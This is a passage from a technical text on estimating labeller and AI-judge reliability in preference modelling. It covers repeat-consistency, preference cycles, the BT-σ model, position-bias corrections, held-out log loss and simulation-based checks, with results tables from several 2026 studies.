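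*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found lower stability for chatbot replies. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days and preferred the same reply in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% for the 46 pairs in which they had first called one reply much better, and 58.6% for the 29 in which they had called it slightly better. The Boltzmann-rational model predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few pairs it could be due to chance.

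Labellers who remember their earlier answers agree with themselves more often than they otherwise would. If a labeller who picks A 60% of the time remembers and copies half of the earlier answers, the agreement rate rises from 52% to 76%, the rate expected from someone who picks A 86% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues made repeats harder to recognise by swapping the two patients and reordering their features. Swapping also exposes a labeller who always picks the first option, because that labeller will contradict every earlier answer.

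Repeating the same comparisons, however often, won't reveal a labeller who always picks the longer reply. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a labeller who consistently misreads the criterion also passes this check.

### Looking for cycles

A labeller who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has produced a cycle, which no set of utilities can explain without error. The three comparisons have eight possible patterns of answers, two of which are cycles, so random choices produce a cycle 25% of the time. Of the two labellers in the earlier joint fit, Nina would produce a cycle about 3% of the time and Omar about 21% of the time.

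This check doesn't require repeated questions or shared utilities, but the same labeller has to judge all three pairs in a triple. That is easy to arrange with AI judges but rare in human data where each person sees a few unrelated pairs. The check also works for an AI judge that passes any repetition test because it always gives the same answer to the same question.

Cycles are rare when the options are far apart in quality, so a low rate may only mean the questions were easy. A labeller who always chooses by length never produces a cycle, but a careful labeller may produce one by comparing A with B on accuracy and B with C on tone.

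### BT-σ

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, tested whether fitted coefficients match cycle rates. Their model, BT-σ, gives each judge k a number σ, and the probability of preferring i to j is

1 / (1 + exp(−(U(i) − U(j))/σ_k))

so β is 1/σ. The judges are eight open language models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters. Each outputs a probability that one option is better, which the researchers calculate from the model's scores for the letters A and B. They average this probability over both display orders. BT-σ then fits the utilities and σ's together, using the probability where the joint likelihood for human data has the observed share of choices. One such probability carries information that would take many repeated answers from a person.

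The experiments used three datasets with human ratings: SummEval (100 articles with 16 summaries each), Topical-Chat (60 dialogues with six replies each) and NovelEval (passages judged for their relevance to a question). The table shows the average rank correlation with the human ratings.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | NovelEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight judges, equal weights | 0.494 | 0.585 | 0.453 |
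| Eight judges, temperature scaling with human labels | 0.502 | 0.584 | – |
| Eight judges, BT-σ | 0.505 | 0.599 | 0.469 |
| Gemma-2-9B alone | 0.504 | 0.594 | 0.453 |

Temperature scaling divides a judge's log-odds by a constant, chosen here to make the probabilities match human labels. The researchers fitted these constants on the test data itself, which should have favoured temperature scaling, yet BT-σ did slightly better without any labels.

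The gains over equal weights are small, between 0.011 and 0.016. BT-σ did worse than equal weights on two of the eight criteria in SummEval and Topical-Chat. The significance tests compared it with a simpler method that averages each option's win probabilities. The NovelEval result covers only seven of 21 questions because the researchers dropped those where the judges' rankings were almost unrelated to the human rankings. Gemma-2-9B alone nearly matched the whole panel. When the researchers reduced its probabilities to plain choices, it scored 0.637 on Topical-Chat, better than any method that used all eight judges. Without human labels, though, a developer would not know which judge to pick.

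The fitted 1/σ correlated strongly with the judges' consistency, measured as the share of triples without a cycle, at 0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on Topical-Chat. Its correlation with the judges' agreement with human ratings was lower, at 0.72 on SummEval and 0.67 on Topical-Chat. With only eight judges, the 95% interval for the 0.72 correlation is about 0.03 to 0.95.

Cycle rates come from the same answers as the coefficients, so they are not an independent measure, although Qian and colleagues call them one. If a judge's answers form many cycles, no set of utilities fits them well, and the judge's coefficient falls. The match between cycle rates and coefficients is good evidence that 1/σ measures consistency, but much weaker evidence that it measures correctness. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent majority with a shared bias would still distort the ranking.

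Binary choices can determine the ratios between several judges' separate coefficients, by the identifiability theorem. Qian and colleagues also write that σ is uninformative with a single judge or with binary choices instead of probabilities, but this doesn't rule out estimating β from human comparisons. Their remark is true of a single judge, or of one factor shared by all judges, because the utilities can absorb it. Their own results support using separate coefficients for several judges, since adding these to binary choices raised the correlation on Topical-Chat from 0.573 to 0.602.

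### When position bias looks like noise

The cycle rates on Topical-Chat suggest another explanation for part of the match. Six replies form 20 triples. If each pair has one winner, at most eight of these can be cycles, a rate of 0.40. The average rate for engagingness was 0.44, so the count apparently included pairs whose winner changed with the display order. A judge that favours one position would then have a high cycle rate, and the same bias lowers its coefficient.

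Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *OSCAR* that averaging over both orders doesn't stop position bias from lowering a judge's fitted β. Suppose a judge has a β of 1 but picks the first of two equally good replies 90% of the time. When one reply is better by 1, the judge picks it 96% of the time if it comes first and 23% of the time if it comes second. The average is 60%, which corresponds to a fitted β of 0.39 (the log-odds). For nearly equal replies, the bias multiplies the fitted β by about 1 − D², where D is the probability of picking the first of two equal replies minus the probability of picking the second. Here D is 0.8, so the factor is 0.36.

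They tested this formula on real AI judges, using one set of prompts to estimate position bias and another to fit the coefficients with and without it. Across 15 judges, the logarithms of the predicted and observed reductions correlated at 0.99. Three other judges could not be included because they had coefficients of zero in at least one fit. One of these chose the first reply in more than 99% of matched comparisons.

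To correct for position bias, a developer has to record which option came first and add a position term for each judge to the log-odds. The same applies to people who favour the first reply. The uncorrected β still measures how little information the averaged answers give, but it underestimates how well the judge responds to quality.

### Predicting held-out answers

A developer can also hide some comparisons, fit the model to the rest, and see how well it predicts the hidden answers. The usual score is log loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the answer the labeller chose. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.69. If separate coefficients predict better than a pooled fit, the differences between labellers are not just noise in the fitted data. The check needs enough answers from each labeller to leave some out.

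It doesn't show that the coefficients measure reliability. In the 70/30 example, every labeller has a β of 2, and the minority simply prefer B. The table shows the log loss of four models with unlimited data.

| Model | How it describes the minority | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | Same as everyone else | 0.65 |
| Joint fit, no negative coefficients | They choose at random | 0.46 |
| Joint fit, negative coefficients allowed | They see that A is better and pick B | 0.37 |
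| Separate utilities for each group | They prefer B | 0.37 |

The second model predicts much better than the pooled fit, although its description of the minority is wrong. The last two models predict equally well, so held-out answers can't show whether the minority are contrarians or people with different tastes.

Prediction is more useful for finding what a model omits. In the OSCAR study, adding the position term lowered the held-out log loss by 14% to 23% on four datasets. On three of them, it also changed which three judges had the lowest coefficients, and so which ones a developer would have dropped.

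The same comparison can detect differences in taste. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each judge's systematic disagreement with the consensus. In its example, a coding expert ranks a correct but terse answer first, while two general judges prefer a polished answer with a fatal bug. All three respond equally strongly to the consensus, so positive coefficients can't explain why the expert reverses the order. The model also predicted held-out answers better on real data from AI judges. If such a term improves prediction, a plain β probably mixes noise with disagreement. Yu and colleagues therefore describe their coefficient as sensitivity to the consensus, not as a judge's overall quality.

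Inaccurate judges can also improve predictions. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, used labelled data to combine the verdicts of many AI judges into a probability that an answer is correct. On RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, keeping only the five most accurate of 174 judges worsened the log loss from 0.006 to 0.013. Li explains that disagreement from weaker judges can indicate which questions are harder, and that the model can learn from the labels which judges' verdicts to reverse.

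### Simulated answers and confidence intervals

The developer can also test whether the method recovers known coefficients. They treat the fitted utilities and coefficients as the truth, simulate answers to the same pairs that each labeller judged, and fit the model to the simulated answers. If the new coefficients are far from the ones that generated the answers, the real estimates can't be trusted.

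Simulating data with known coefficients and then estimating them exposes missing links between labellers, shortages of data, and algorithms that get stuck. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, the two labellers had no pair in common. If their coefficients had a true ratio of 10 in a simulation, an algorithm that started from equal coefficients would estimate a ratio near 1.

A successful recovery shows only that the method works if labellers behave as the model assumes. The developer can also simulate labellers who break the assumptions. In one calculation for OSCAR by Liu and colleagues, the judge has a true coefficient of 1 and a moderate preference for the first reply, and the better reply comes first 40% of the time. A fit without a position term estimates the coefficient as 0.53.

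Confidence intervals show whether chance could explain the differences between labellers. With 1,000 answers each from Maya and Tom, the interval for the ratio of their coefficients excluded 1. The coefficients therefore almost certainly differ, though the interval can't show why.

The intervals also have to allow for answers that are not independent. If several judges compare replies to the same ambiguous prompt, the ambiguity affects all their answers, and treating those answers as independent makes the intervals too narrow. OSCAR's intervals allow for this, and in simulations its 95% intervals for win probabilities contained the true value 94.4% to 95.2% of the time. The simulated answers came from a model that the method could fit, as was also true of the similar coverage results of Xu and colleagues.

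As with the pooled fit, more data doesn't correct a wrong model. For the judge with a β of 1 who picks the first of two equal replies 90% of the time, 10,000 answers about pairs with a known gap of 1, shown in random order, would give a 95% interval for β of about 0.35 to 0.43, which excludes the true value.
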